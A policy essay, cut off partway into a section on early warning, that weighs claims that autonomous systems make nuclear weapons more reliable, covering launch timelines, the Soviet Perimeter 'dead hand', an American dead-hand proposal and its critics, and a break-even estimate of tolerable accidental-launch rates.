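# Autonomous systems and the reliability of nuclear weapons: the claim and the replies

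## What a reliable nuclear weapon is, and what the claim says

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, sensors, links and procedures by which a state detects an attack, decides how to respond, and sends or withholds an order to launch nuclear weapons. Nine states have nuclear weapons, but fourteen have NC3 systems, according to Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues' (2019) report on a workshop of fifty specialists at Stanford University. Outsiders know the American system best. It consists of perhaps 250 ground, air and space systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and the Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on sustaining and modernising it from 2025 to 2034.

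Computers already do part of this work, and strategists disagree about how much more they should do. An autonomous system carries out a task without further human action once someone has switched it on, whether it follows fixed rules or has learned its behaviour from data. In a 2019 article, the security scholars Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green made a guarded case that such systems, used properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable, lower the risk of accidents and buy time for leaders in a crisis. They also warned that uncrewed nuclear delivery vehicles could cause accidents and miscalculation, and they called many of the gains they listed speculative.

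### Always and never

A reliable nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use and never go off otherwise, whereas a reliable pump or car mostly just has to work when someone wants it to. The political scientist Peter Feaver has called the two demands on nuclear weapons the always/never dilemma. Scott Sagan, also a political scientist, wrote in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* that American commanders had in effect been ordered "to do the impossible". They had to be able to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice on any day of the year, while also preventing every accidental or unauthorised launch.

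The demands conflict because the same controls affect both. A lock that needs a code stops a rogue officer from firing, but it also stops a loyal officer if the code does not arrive. A government can avoid this problem by giving lower-level commanders launch authority early in a crisis, but then it has to trust all of them. Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, argues that states which delegate in this way endanger stability.

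Automation can both improve and undermine the safety of the same weapon. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States took their missiles off wartime targets. According to reports that Horowitz and his co-authors collected, computers on each side could restore those targets in about ten seconds, which helped make the change acceptable to both countries' leaders. The same reports describe Russian missiles that automatically revert to their wartime targets if someone launches them without a flight plan. If that is right, the automation cancels the safety gain in the kind of accident where it would have mattered.

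Some measures help both halves. A warning sensor that makes fewer errors of every kind is less likely to miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, and much of the optimism about automation rests on cases like this. In other cases, someone has to choose a balance. Dumbacher, of the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that deterrence depends on the expectation that the military will retaliate as soon as the president gives a legal order, while past reforms aimed to stop rogue commanders and prevent mistakes. Paul Davis wanted American modernisation to lean further towards "never", with more emphasis on assured control and on avoiding accidents and ill-informed use (*What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, 2019).

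### From warning to launch

An American launch on warning of attack takes six steps. Sensors detect a missile, warning teams assess the report, the president decides, the president and later the launch crews authenticate the order, the Pentagon transmits it, and the crews launch. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Bruce Blair, 2019) lays out how long each step would take if Russia fired an intercontinental missile and the president wanted to respond before it landed.

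| Minutes after the Russian launch | Step | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect | An infrared satellite picks up the missile's hot exhaust |
| 4 | Assess | Warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4–10 | Assess | Officers reach the president; the head of US Strategic Command explains the threat and the options |
| 10–17 | Decide | The president deliberates; ground radars detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15 |
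| 17–17.5 | Authenticate | The president names an option and proves his or her identity with codes |
| 18–20 | Transmit | The Pentagon war room sends an order half the length of a tweet |
| 20–22 | Authenticate | Crews check the order's codes, then target and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | Launch | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | | Russian warheads begin to explode on American soil |

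Strategists call this launch on warning, which means firing in response to sensor reports before any warhead has landed. Every estimate gives the president only a small part of the half hour, but the estimates differ a good deal. Blair puts it at about seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts put it at less than ten. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist on nuclear proliferation, puts it at two or three at best. The estimates seem to differ mostly in how long they allow for working out whether the alarm is real, and nobody outside the government can check that figure.

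The order of events matters as much as the total time. American warning procedure relies on two independent kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, so that a fault in one is not mistaken for an attack. On Blair's timetable, the radar data arrive between minutes 10 and 15, after the president has heard the briefing and begun choosing a response.

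The Congressional Research Service estimates that a missile from a submarine close to the American coast might arrive in half the time, or roughly fifteen minutes. In the procedure Blair describes, ten minutes pass before the president begins to weigh the options, and five more pass between the choice and the first missile leaving its silo, which leaves no time for the decision. Blair adds that cruise missiles from stealthy submarines would probably reach their targets undetected.

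Here, "buying time" would mean that if better software cut detection, assessment and briefing from ten minutes to five, a president facing the intercontinental missile would have twelve minutes to think instead of the seven Blair allows. But a government could equally use the saved time to launch sooner, and Horowitz and his co-authors noted that a procedure with fewer steps may also have fewer safeguards. Blair, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) cites him, held that nobody can reverse the order once it has gone out, so a mistake could not be repaired later. A relay that reliably delivers genuine orders will also reliably deliver false ones, and Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command, whose job at that stage is to repeat the Pentagon's message, mistakenly sent out a practice launch order as a real one.

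The president can also delay a decision to retaliate, because submarine-launched missiles might survive an attack on American territory and bombers can leave their bases early. The National Security Archive (2019) describes a critique in which Carter administration officials objected that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, but that policy should not require it. The pressure to decide quickly comes from geography and missile speed, but also from a choice to keep land-based missiles that an enemy could destroy in their silos.

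The American president alone makes the decision, however long it takes. In *All the King's Weapons*, Mackenzie Knight-Boyle (2025) traces this sole authority to a policy that the National Security Council adopted in 1948. She also recalls how fragile the arrangement can be. After the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life in 1981, his clothes went into the hospital rubbish with his nuclear code card in a pocket, and the FBI had to retrieve it. Hayes and colleagues found that national systems differ technically and share no standards of performance, so the American timings are only an example.

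### Second strikes, stability and the loop

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. To retaliate, it needs surviving missiles, a living leader to order their use, and a way to transmit the order. An attack meant to kill the leaders or cut their communications with the nuclear forces is called decapitation. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, judged that American second-strike retaliation "leans precariously on a vulnerable command system". The United States tries to protect itself against decapitation with aircraft, including a modified Boeing 747 that serves as a flying command post and a modified 707 that relays orders to submarines.

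Strategic stability has a narrow and a broad meaning, and people on opposite sides of the automation debate sometimes misunderstand each other by mixing them. In the narrow sense, it means that no nuclear power gains by striking first. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) also gives the broad sense, which is the absence of military conflict between nuclear-armed states. A machine that guaranteed retaliation would make a decapitation strike pointless and so improve stability in the narrow sense, but it could also malfunction and start a war, which would end stability in the broad sense.

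A human is *in* the loop if the system cannot act without that person's approval, *on* the loop if the person can only stop it, and *out* of the loop if nobody has any role once the system is on. Schwartz and Horowitz use the phrase "automating nuclear weapons use" only for a computer system that could, once turned on, launch nuclear weapons without further human intervention. The three positions describe formal powers, so a president with two minutes to decide, a single recommendation and no independent information is still in the loop.

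### Fixed rules and learned behaviour

Most of the automation with a track record in nuclear operations follows if-then rules that engineers wrote. It has worked in early warning, targeting and launch control for decades. One American system, which entered service in 1968, carried launch messages to the forces. Once a person had started it, it could send the message even if an attack then destroyed the command centres. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, compare this kind of automation to aircraft autopilots and the feedback controls of nuclear power plants. Such automation performs steadily and without fatigue, as long as its designers foresaw the conditions it operates in.

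In machine learning, engineers supply data instead of rules, and the system infers patterns from the data. Its outputs are probabilities. This makes it useful for tasks where nobody can write down the rules, such as spotting unusual activity in hours of reconnaissance video. Engineers call both kinds of system brittle because they can fail suddenly and completely. A rule-based program fails in situations its rules don't cover, while a learned one fails in situations unlike its training data. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019), which brings together fourteen experts, warns that the difference from the training data may be slight.

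The behavior of a rule-based system is easier to predict than that of a neural network. An inspector can read a list of rules, work out what the system will do in a given case and look for cases that the rules leave out, though this is hard in a large program. With a neural network, engineers can print every number inside it and still be unable to establish why training produced those numbers. They have to rely on testing, which requires examples. Hruby and Miller note that sensors have recorded plenty of missile launches, and that physical models of rocket combustion can fill gaps for newer missiles. Failures of early-warning systems are much rarer, so designers would have to invent most of the data. An enemy can also tamper with training data or craft inputs that fool the system, and such tampering is often hard to detect until the system has made a mistake.

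For these reasons Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green mostly had rule-based systems in mind when they wrote about automation, and they thought the machine learning of 2019 was too immature to run nuclear tasks independently of human control. The technology has advanced a lot since then, but more capable models do not supply the missing data. Schwartz and Horowitz still listed the lack of real-world data on nuclear war among the main obstacles in 2025.

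### What could become more reliable

"Autonomous systems make nuclear weapons more reliable" is at least five claims, and a reader can accept some and reject others without contradiction.

- **Surer retaliation.** The order to strike back gets through whatever the enemy does. In its mild form this means tougher communications, such as networks that repair themselves after jamming or long-endurance drones that stand in for lost satellites, and Hruby and Miller consider such uses relatively low in risk and probably stabilising. In its extreme form it means a machine that acts when the leaders cannot. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter for that contingency, and two American strategists proposed an automated response system for their own country in 2019. Hruby and Miller want states to avoid automated retaliatory launch altogether.
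- **Better warning.** A false positive is a reported attack that is not happening, like the one that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov declined to believe in 1983. A false negative is a real attack that the system misses. Anyone can reduce one kind by tolerating more of the other, simply by making the alarm less or more sensitive, so the interesting claim is that automation would reduce both.
- **Better decisions.** Software could sort a flood of data, or set out options and their consequences faster than a staff can. The weapon itself becomes no surer to fire. What improves, if anything does, is the chance that a leader orders its use only when he or she would still want to after a week's reflection.
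- **More believable threats.** An enemy may doubt that a leader would really carry out a suicidal threat, and may doubt it less if the leader has handed the matter to a machine. This claim sits awkwardly with the others, because the threat gains force from the very loss of control that the "never" half of the requirement forbids.
- **Surer delivery.** An uncrewed aircraft or submarine could stay out longer than one with a crew, and so be harder to find and destroy before it attacks. Hruby and Miller doubted that the software of 2021 could reliably identify objects, steer without satellite navigation or resist cyberattack, and they favoured a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons until the technology had proved itself.

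A device can be reliable in one of these senses and unreliable in another. Perimeter, if it worked, made Soviet retaliation more certain but did not make Soviet missile warning more accurate. An argument for reliability in one sense is therefore not evidence of reliability in the others, although writers on both sides fairly often treat it that way.

### Optimists and pessimists

Schwartz and Horowitz sort the literature into automation optimists and automation pessimists, though they acknowledge that many scholars hold some of both views. The optimists first argue that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones shorten the time to respond, which gives a first strike a better chance of destroying the command system before it can act. They say automation could take away that chance. They add that AI can sift far more sensor data than people can under pressure,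 and that it could search a country's own NC3 for weaknesses or help verify arms control treaties from satellite images.

Pessimists answer that the systems will sometimes fail, and that automation bias and speed make failure worse. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The "flash crash" of 2010 illustrates the danger of speed, because automated trading wiped around a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. Markets recovered, but the destruction of a city could not be reversed. Pessimists also fear hackers, and Schwartz and Horowitz can cite an experiment in support. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran war games with military officers, officials and academics, and gave some groups a way to exploit a cyber weakness in the opponent's NC3. Many used it, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups that had it launched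 a nuclear attack. This is good evidence that a vulnerable command system is dangerous, but weaker evidence against automation itself, since a command system can be open to hackers without any autonomy in it. An optimist would also reply that software might find the weakness first.

The camps disagree much less about the launch decision, which very few scholars want to automate. Schwartz and Horowitz count Cox and Williams on the hopeful side for their views on early warning and arms control, but Cox and Williams also write, "We cannot outsource nuclear decision-making." The American military agrees. General Anthony Cotton, as commander of US Strategic Command, wanted AI to speed up human decisions but promised to keep a human in the loop. Most of the current disagreement is therefore about the steps before and after the president's decision, and whether using machines there would leave the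 president better informed or merely hurried.

Governments, however, may weigh the matter differently from scholars. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green predicted that the states most likely to accept risky forms of automation are those that fear for their second-strike capability. A government confident that its forces would survive has little to gain from a faster or more automatic response and sees mainly the risk of an accident. A government that expects to lose its leaders or its missiles in the first half hour may accept that risk and automate its warning, its choice of targets or the launch. Perimeter fits this pattern, but Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green already knew about it when they made the prediction, so it is not an independent test.

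If they are right, how safe a government feels is what matters, and software makes that feeling hard to correct because satellites can photograph a missile silo but not what an algorithm can do. The case that worries Boulanin is a state that adopts untested technology, or changes its nuclear doctrine, only because it believes, correctly or not, that a rival's AI could defeat its ability to retaliate.

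## Retaliation without a living commander: automated launch systems

Soviet leaders of the early 1980s feared a Western first strike and doubted that they could retaliate. Documents that the National Security Archive (2018) published on Operation RYaN, a KGB effort to detect signs of a coming attack, show that the fear reached the Politburo and the General Staff in the autumn of 1983. For *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a Pentagon study, Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) interviewed Viktor Surikov, who had spent more than thirty years building and testing Soviet missiles and their control systems. Surikov said that well-informed leaders did not trust Soviet communications, launchers and missiles to survive an attack, and that Soviet planning therefore leaned towards striking first. Other Soviet specialists remembered a policy of waiting for explosions on Soviet soil before launching. If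 Surikov was right, a reliable way to retaliate would have removed one reason for starting a nuclear war.

The Soviet Union tried to make retaliation possible without a living commander through Perimeter, a "dead hand" system that launches nuclear weapons, or passes on the authority to launch them, when leaders can no longer act.

### How Perimeter works

A Russian launch order normally travels through a computer network called Kazbek. According to Ryabikhin's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019), the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a portable terminal, the "nuclear briefcase", and missile command posts receive permission to fire only when codes arrive from at least two of the three. Perimeter duplicates this network in case an attack destroys it.

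The most common account of Perimeter combines Michael Depp and Paul Scharre's description in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks) with one that David Hoffman, who wrote a book on the system, gave to Daily Kos (2009).

1. In a crisis, the leaders switch the system on.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The design that Surikov described had seismic, light and radiation sensors.
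3. If the sensors report explosions, the system waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders. If they answer, the normal chain of command stays in charge.
4. If nobody answers, launch authority passes to a few relatively junior officers in a concrete globe deep under a small town outside Moscow. They have a checklist with three questions: whether the switch is on, whether all contact with the Kremlin and the commanders has stopped, and whether there is seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes.
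5. If all three answers are yes, the officers may launch command rockets. These carry powerful radio transmitters, and as they fly they relay a launch order to the surviving missiles on land and in submarines.

The rockets were one part of a larger relay network. Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* (2018) translates a 2018 Russian news agency report that describes command rockets in concrete silos and others on trucks that kept moving. The report also describes a flying command post that could trail an eight-kilometre antenna, and relay aircraft for distant regions and for submarines.

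Depp and Scharre think Perimeter was meant to spare Soviet leaders from making a hasty decision on incomplete information. A general secretary who received an ambiguous warning could switch Perimeter on and wait to see whether anything exploded, because killing him would no longer prevent retaliation. On this account, a false radar alarm alone could not launch the missiles, since the checklist required evidence of actual explosions. A nuclear accident near Moscow that also cut the telephone lines would be more dangerous.

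### What the account rests on

Very little of the information about Perimeter comes from official sources. Ryabikhin, a Russian researcher who once served in the Soviet Air Force, cites the defence ministry's website for its existence and its introduction in 1986, but he attributes nearly everything else said about it to rumour. KPBS (2009), an American public broadcaster, dates its introduction to 1984, and West Hawaii Today (2012) dates it to 1985.

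The details come mostly from a few retired insiders. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* recounts that Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had been assigned to perfect the troubled system, talked at length to the journalist Nicholas Thompson. When Thompson described the system to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey said he hoped the Soviets had been more sensible.

These insiders disagree on whether the Soviet Union ever built a version that needed no officers. Surikov said that he and his staff designed one in which sensors would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or cut off. His institute's director and the Central Committee secretary for military industry approved it. Marshal Akhromeev, evidently while he was chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of General Korobushin, and the automatic trigger "was never realized". Hoffman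 likewise said that Soviet planners drew up a fully automatic system but abandoned it as too risky. Vitalii Kataev, a defence adviser to the Soviet leadership, gave an opposing account. According to a summary of it by the blogger Rijmenants (2010), once the leaders had unblocked the system, a flash, a shock wave in the ground or a rise in radiation would launch the command rockets without further human action.

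Surikov's version seems more likely. He had designed the automatic trigger and might have been expected to boast of it, yet he said that his superiors rejected it. Kataev may have been describing the same design before its rejection, and his account comes here through a blogger. None of this is certain, however. Hines wrote up the Surikov interview from notes, without a transcript. He and his colleagues tried to question people separately so that one witness would not influence another, but *Interview with Colonel General Varfolomei Vladimirovich Korobushin* lists Kataev as a participant in the general's interview. Russian Defense Policy also reports that some writers believe the sensors never became part of Perimeter. If they are right, the officers in the bunker would have needed another way to learn of the explosions.

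Russian officers have since confirmed that Perimeter still exists but have said little more. General Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a newspaper in 2011 that it remained on combat duty. In 2018 Viktor Yesin called it "functioning" and "even improved". American writers often repeat this as an official statement, but Yesin, the missile forces' chief of staff in 1994–96, was speaking as a former officer. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that Vladimir Putin wanted further upgrades to nuclear command and control, though the newspaper itself brought up Perimeter. The Russian command system has not always been in good repair. In 1997 the defence minister, Igor Rodionov, warned President Yeltsin in a letter that nobody could guarantee the reliability of Russia's control systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*.

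Asked whether Perimeter could guarantee retaliation, Yesin answered that Russia would have few means left by the time the system operated, because it could launch only the missiles that had survived. His American readers tend to leave out this qualification. An automated launch system makes it more certain that the launch order will be sent, but it does not protect the weapons.

### The case for an American dead hand

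Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who taught nuclear strategy and command to American officers, proposed in 2019 that the United States consider a dead hand of its own. Their article, which appears on the website of the US Air Force's Air University, argues that new Russian and Chinese weapons are shrinking the time between warning and impact, so a president may be unable to choose a response and send the order before the weapons land. An enemy who thinks the United States might fail to respond is less deterred from attacking. They argue that an automated response would restore deterrence because it would not depend on the president's speed.

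Lowther and McGiffin also described three other remedies. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, for example by putting its land-based missiles on roads and railways, though this would upend a modernisation plan then priced at $494 billion over ten years. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could station missiles close to its rivals, so that they too would lose warning time and might agree to negotiate. They wrote that their main concern was the shrinking time to respond to an attack, and that all four options carried serious risk.

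In the automated version, the president would decide in peacetime how to respond to each kind of attack. Software would then detect an attack, choose the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out. The authors stressed that this went well beyond Perimeter, since the system would assess the incoming threat itself. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, pointed out that such a system might not wait for a nuclear explosion. That would be a large difference from Perimeter, which, as most witnesses describe it, acts after a city or base has blown up and the leaders have gone silent. The American system could act on a sensor report while the president was alive and reachable, so any weakness in the sensors would make the launch decision less reliable.

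### Whether warning time is shrinking

Flight times have fallen since the 1950s, when Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States. Lowther and McGiffin quoted a RAND engineer's estimate that hypersonic cruise missiles, which fly at around five times the speed of sound, would take perhaps six minutes from launch to impact. They noted that these weapons were still in development, and were more worried about stealthy cruise missiles, which already existed and could fly low along winding routes that radars do not cover.

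O’Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, examined the new Russian weapons individually and reached a different conclusion. The Avangard glide vehicle, which manoeuvres towards its target through the atmosphere, is slower over a long route than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more warning. They may not know where the vehicles will land, but they would probably know how many were coming. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, can threaten ports but cannot reach the military headquarters at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. O’Brien thought Russia had built such weapons mainly to get past American missile defences, as Putin had openly said.

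He conceded that a cruise missile fired from a submarine off the coast could hit Washington with little warning. But Soviet submarines could also do this during the Cold War, perhaps in larger numbers, and the United States responded by spreading its leaders across several fixed and mobile sites. Lowther and McGiffin are right that a surprise attack on the capital is possible, but their claim that technology has recently transformed the danger is less convincing.

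The proposed remedy also fits this threat poorly. Faster software shortens the time between detecting a missile and responding to it. If sensors miss a cruise missile, nothing triggers the software, so an automated system that relies on warning has no advantage over a president who relies on it. A system like Perimeter would still work because it reacts to explosions, but the speed of the response would then hardly matter.

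### Whether the president must decide in minutes

In 2019, Lowther and McGiffin gave the president six minutes at most to decide, and conceded that artificial intelligence might relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree". Five years later they made the good point that presidents do not take part in the regular exercises of the nuclear command system, so a president would be facing the decision for the first time.

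Horowitz told Field that a country with a secure second-strike capability can tolerate a shorter warning because it can always retaliate later. In their article, Lowther and McGiffin argue against a policy of waiting because it means accepting the deaths of many Americans in the first strike. They are right about the deaths, but their own system has the same problem, because launching American missiles sooner does not stop the warheads already in flight. An earlier launch might destroy some weapons that the enemy had held back, and it would save American missiles from being hit in their silos. Otherwise, an automated response saves lives only by deterring the enemy from attacking.

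O'Brien suggested several cheaper ways to give a president more time to decide. The government could add mobile command posts and backup communications, or restore mid-air refuelling to the next presidential aircraft so that the president could stay in the air longer. These measures leave the decision with a person.

### Whether doubt invites attack

An enemy would have to destroy or disable nearly all of the United States' nuclear forces at once to disarm it, and some American missile submarines are always at sea. Lowther and McGiffin say the balance is moving against the United States but do not discuss those submarines, which is a serious gap in their case.

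Surviving submarines do not guarantee retaliation, however, because their crews still need an order to launch. According to West Hawaii Today, Yarynich moved from Perimeter to a General Staff think tank, where he concluded from computer models that the command system was the most important and most vulnerable part of the nuclear forces. Blair thought much the same of the American system. An attacker might hope that the surviving submarines would receive no orders.

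O'Brien's remedy for this was the letter of last resort, which Britain uses. The prime minister writes to each submarine captain with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government, and the letter stays sealed in a safe on board. Arceneaux warns that states endanger stability when they hand launch authority to lower commanders. This warning applies most strongly when many officers receive that authority early in a crisis, and less to a captain who may act on the letter only after the government has been destroyed. But the captain has to judge whether that has happened, and a broken radio could mislead him.

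If officers really did sit in the bunker, Perimeter is also a form of delegation. The machine signals when the officers' authority to launch begins, and they decide whether to use it. The alternatives differ mostly in who makes the final judgement and what could mislead them.

| Arrangement | Who makes the last judgement | A way it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sturdier communications and mobile command posts | A surviving leader | No leader survives |
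| Letter of last resort | A submarine captain | The captain mistakes a radio failure for the end of the government |
| Perimeter with officers | Duty officers in a bunker | A nuclear accident coincides with a loss of contact |
| Lowther and McGiffin's system on automatic | Nobody at the time, since the president chose in advance | A false report of attack matches a planned scenario |

An attacker would have to defeat every arrangement the defender has for retaliating, so each one adds less deterrence than the one before. A dead hand would add a good deal to the security of a state with a few missiles in known silos and one vulnerable capital, but much less to that of the United States.

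### Whether a machine removes the doubt

O'Brien's strongest objection is that the machine might receive unreliable information. Before a crisis, an opponent has every reason to feed false or misleading data to American sensors. Once fighting starts, the satellites, aircraft and communications links that supply the data are among the first targets. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the success of computers at the board game Go, but noted that such a program learns by playing repeatedly and nuclear war allows no repetition. O'Brien added that a Go program always has the correct position of every stone, whereas a command system in a war might have false or incomplete information.

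Engineers could make the system tolerate gaps and odd readings, but O'Brien asked how it would then do any better than the people it replaced. Someone would also have to set its tolerance before knowing what the crisis would look like. If the system were too sensitive, it might fire because a conventional strike had knocked out a radar.

Horowitz also objected that a learning system would have to train on simulated attacks. Its designers could measure only how well it recognised the attacks they had imagined.

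Lowther (2019) replied to the critics that October in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complaining that they had misrepresented his argument. The earlier article's title was deliberately provocative, he wrote, and artificial intelligence was one of four options it offered. He again worried that both the peacetime communications network and the thinner one meant to survive an attack might fail before a president could act. He also expected competition with Russia and China to change the order of events, so that leaders would decide on a response first and machines would then detect the attack and direct the forces.

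Lowther's best argument was that sceptics expect a machine to be perfect, although people make mistakes under stress and in groups. The United States has avoided nuclear disaster by adding layers of protection around fallible individuals, he said, and could do the same with software. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects automation because it can fail. It does not show that the automated system would fail less often than the present one, and some of the protective layers in that record were people who did not believe a machine's output. Lowther also did not answer O'Brien on the speed of glide vehicles or on the submarines. If the chief danger is that communications will fail, the direct solution is better communications, which an automated system would need anyway to reach the missiles.

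### The 2024 version

Lowther and McGiffin later proposed a more detailed design in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. After an election, the new president would meet advisers, go through a wide set of possible attacks and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster than today's and show the president the preselected response that best fitted the attack under way. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the nearest scenario and authorise the response itself. In a grave crisis, the president could switch from manual to automatic mode and tell the opponent so.

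The manual mode would be useful even without the rest of the proposal. It would make presidents think about nuclear war before they had to fight one, and leave them free to change their minds. One argument for the proposal is that decisions under extreme stress are often bad, which is a good reason to prepare a response but less clearly a reason to make it binding. A president choosing a response in advance could not know that the attack would be a single missile, that the enemy's leader would telephone to call it an accident, or that the radar would have been malfunctioning all week. A living president can take such facts into account or wait an hour. In automatic mode, the system carries out the response chosen for the closest scenario, even if the match is poor.

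To guard against error, the 2024 article requires several algorithms of different design to agree on each assessment before the data move forward. If they disagree, a person steps in. It compares this arrangement to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up, and notes that redundant safety features prevented a nuclear explosion in about three dozen American nuclear weapons accidents.

Suppose, for illustration, that three algorithms each wrongly report an attack in 1% of doubtful situations and each miss 5% of real attacks. If their errors are independent, all three will raise the same false alarm in only one doubtful situation in a million. But at least one will miss about 14% of real attacks, and the system will then refer the decision to a person who, by the proposal's own reasoning, has no time to make it. If all three algorithms learned from the same simulated attacks, their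 errors could also coincide, and the true rate of shared false alarms might be much closer to 1%. Depp and Scharre raise the option of training two systems on different data for this reason, but they still want the United States to renounce dead hands explicitly and strengthen its second-strike forces instead.

### People as the weak link

A common argument for automation, which does not depend on warning time, is that people may fail to carry out the order. A 1972 exercise suggests that they might hesitate. Soviet generals told Leonid Brezhnev that an American attack would kill 80 million of his citizens and then asked him to push a button. According to a general who was present, Brezhnev "trembled" and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence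 Failure*).

Harold Hering, a former American missile officer, told Radiolab (2017) that further down the chain of command, two officers each decode a launch order and confirm it with one another, so that neither can launch alone. This rule is meant to stop a rogue officer, but it also lets either officer stop a genuine launch.

Refusals by crews seem unlikely to prevent retaliation, though. If one crew in ten refused, nine-tenths of the surviving missiles would still launch, and no attacker could base a plan on that reduction. Refusal would matter only if it were widespread, most likely because many crews had the same reason to doubt the order. Retaliation is more vulnerable at the top, where a single leader may be dead, unreachable or unwilling to order it.

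The known cases of hesitation all come from occasions when launching would have been a mistake, because nobody has ever received a genuine order to retaliate with nuclear weapons. One is Stanislav Petrov's disbelief of a missile warning in 1983. Another occurred during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, when American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. By a crew member's later account, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready, but Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked him out of it. Other Soviet submariners have questioned parts of the story. If it is broadly true, the crew faced something like two of the three conditions on the Perimeter checklist even though there was no war, since they had lost contact with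 their commanders and could hear explosions.

An automated launch system would remove officers who might wrongly refuse a genuine launch order or rightly refuse a mistaken one. There is limited evidence of officers refusing mistaken orders, but none of officers refusing genuine ones, because no such order has been given.

Governments that distrust their officers may find automated launch appealing. A dictator who fears a coup has reason not to give generals the power to launch, and also to suspect that they would disobey him or surrender once he was dead. A machine seems to solve both problems. Soviet designers reasoned similarly about missile warning. Ryabikhin reports that they removed a channel that let operators judge the satellite picture for themselves, because an operator was less expert than the people who wrote the algorithm and was subject to emotion. Yet if Surikov is right, the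 marshal in charge of the Soviet General Staff refused to remove officers from the launch decision. Even with a machine, the leaders would have had to trust the programmers, the technicians who maintained the sensors, and whoever guarded the switch.

### A break-even sum

How safe would an automated system have to be to justify its risks? A simple sum gives a rough idea, though all the numbers in it are invented. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a nuclear attack without the system, *r* the share of that risk which the system removes by deterring attackers, and *m* the yearly chance that the system launches by mistake. The system prevents as many disasters as it causes when

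*m* = *p* × *r*

Suppose that the yearly chance of attack is 0.1% and that the system halves it. This lowers the yearly chance by 0.05 percentage points, so the system is worth having only if it causes a mistaken launch less than once in 2,000 years. If the yearly chance of attack were 1%, the limit would be once in 200 years.

The assumption that the system halves the risk is generous. If submarines and sturdy communications already deter almost anyone who can be deterred, the dead hand may remove only 5% of the risk, which lowers the tolerable rate to one mistake in 20,000 years. Deterrence also cannot remove some of the risk. RAND, an American research institute, examined three ways an unintended nuclear war could start: a false alarm, the escalation of a conventional war near Russia, and Russia's own dead hand falsely indicating an attack. The certainty of retaliation does little to stop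 a government that believes it is already under attack.

The calculation treats every launch as equally bad. If a mistaken launch would on average do twice as much harm as an attack that the system prevents, the limit tightens to one mistaken launch in 4,000 years. The calculation also ignores how the other side responds. A rival might build a similar system. If each system made a mistake once in 2,000 years on average, there would be a mistake once in 1,000 years on average, and the missiles launched by one system's mistake could set off the other. Or the rival might become readier to strike first in a crisis, which would raise *p*.

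The limit of one mistake in 2,000 calendar years doesn't account for how rarely the system would run. Leaders would switch it on only in a crisis, perhaps for three or four days in an average year, or 1% of the time, so the limit would permit one mistake in every twenty years of actual operation. Even that may be hard to achieve, because the system would be running on days when radars were failing, opponents were jamming communications and forces were moving on alert.

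Nobody could verify any of these rates by experience. Being 95% confident that mistakes happen less than once in 2,000 years would require about 6,000 years of operation without a mistake. Perimeter has existed for about forty years without launching anything in error, but it has presumably been off for most of that time. Even if it had been on throughout, that record would establish with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 7% a year.

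## Detecting an attack: machines, false alarms and the people who trust them

Many strategists who reject automated launch still want more software in missile warning, where a person would still decide how to respond to an alarm. Depp and Scharre argued in War on the Rocks that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning, and Cox and Williams were hopeful for much the same reason. Better warning would help meet both halves of the always/never requirement, so this is probably the most attractive version of the claim that machines make nuclear weapons more reliable.

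### The case for machines in early warning

A warning centre has to work out whether a hot spot in a satellite image and a blip on a radar screen are the same missile, or a missile at all. Engineers call combining such readings sensor fusion. A centre with only one sensor has to accept more false alarms to miss fewer launches. A second source of information about the same object lets it reduce both, because few things other than a missile glow like a rocket engine and then climb along a missile's path. Software can compare thousands of such readings faster than a shift of analysts.

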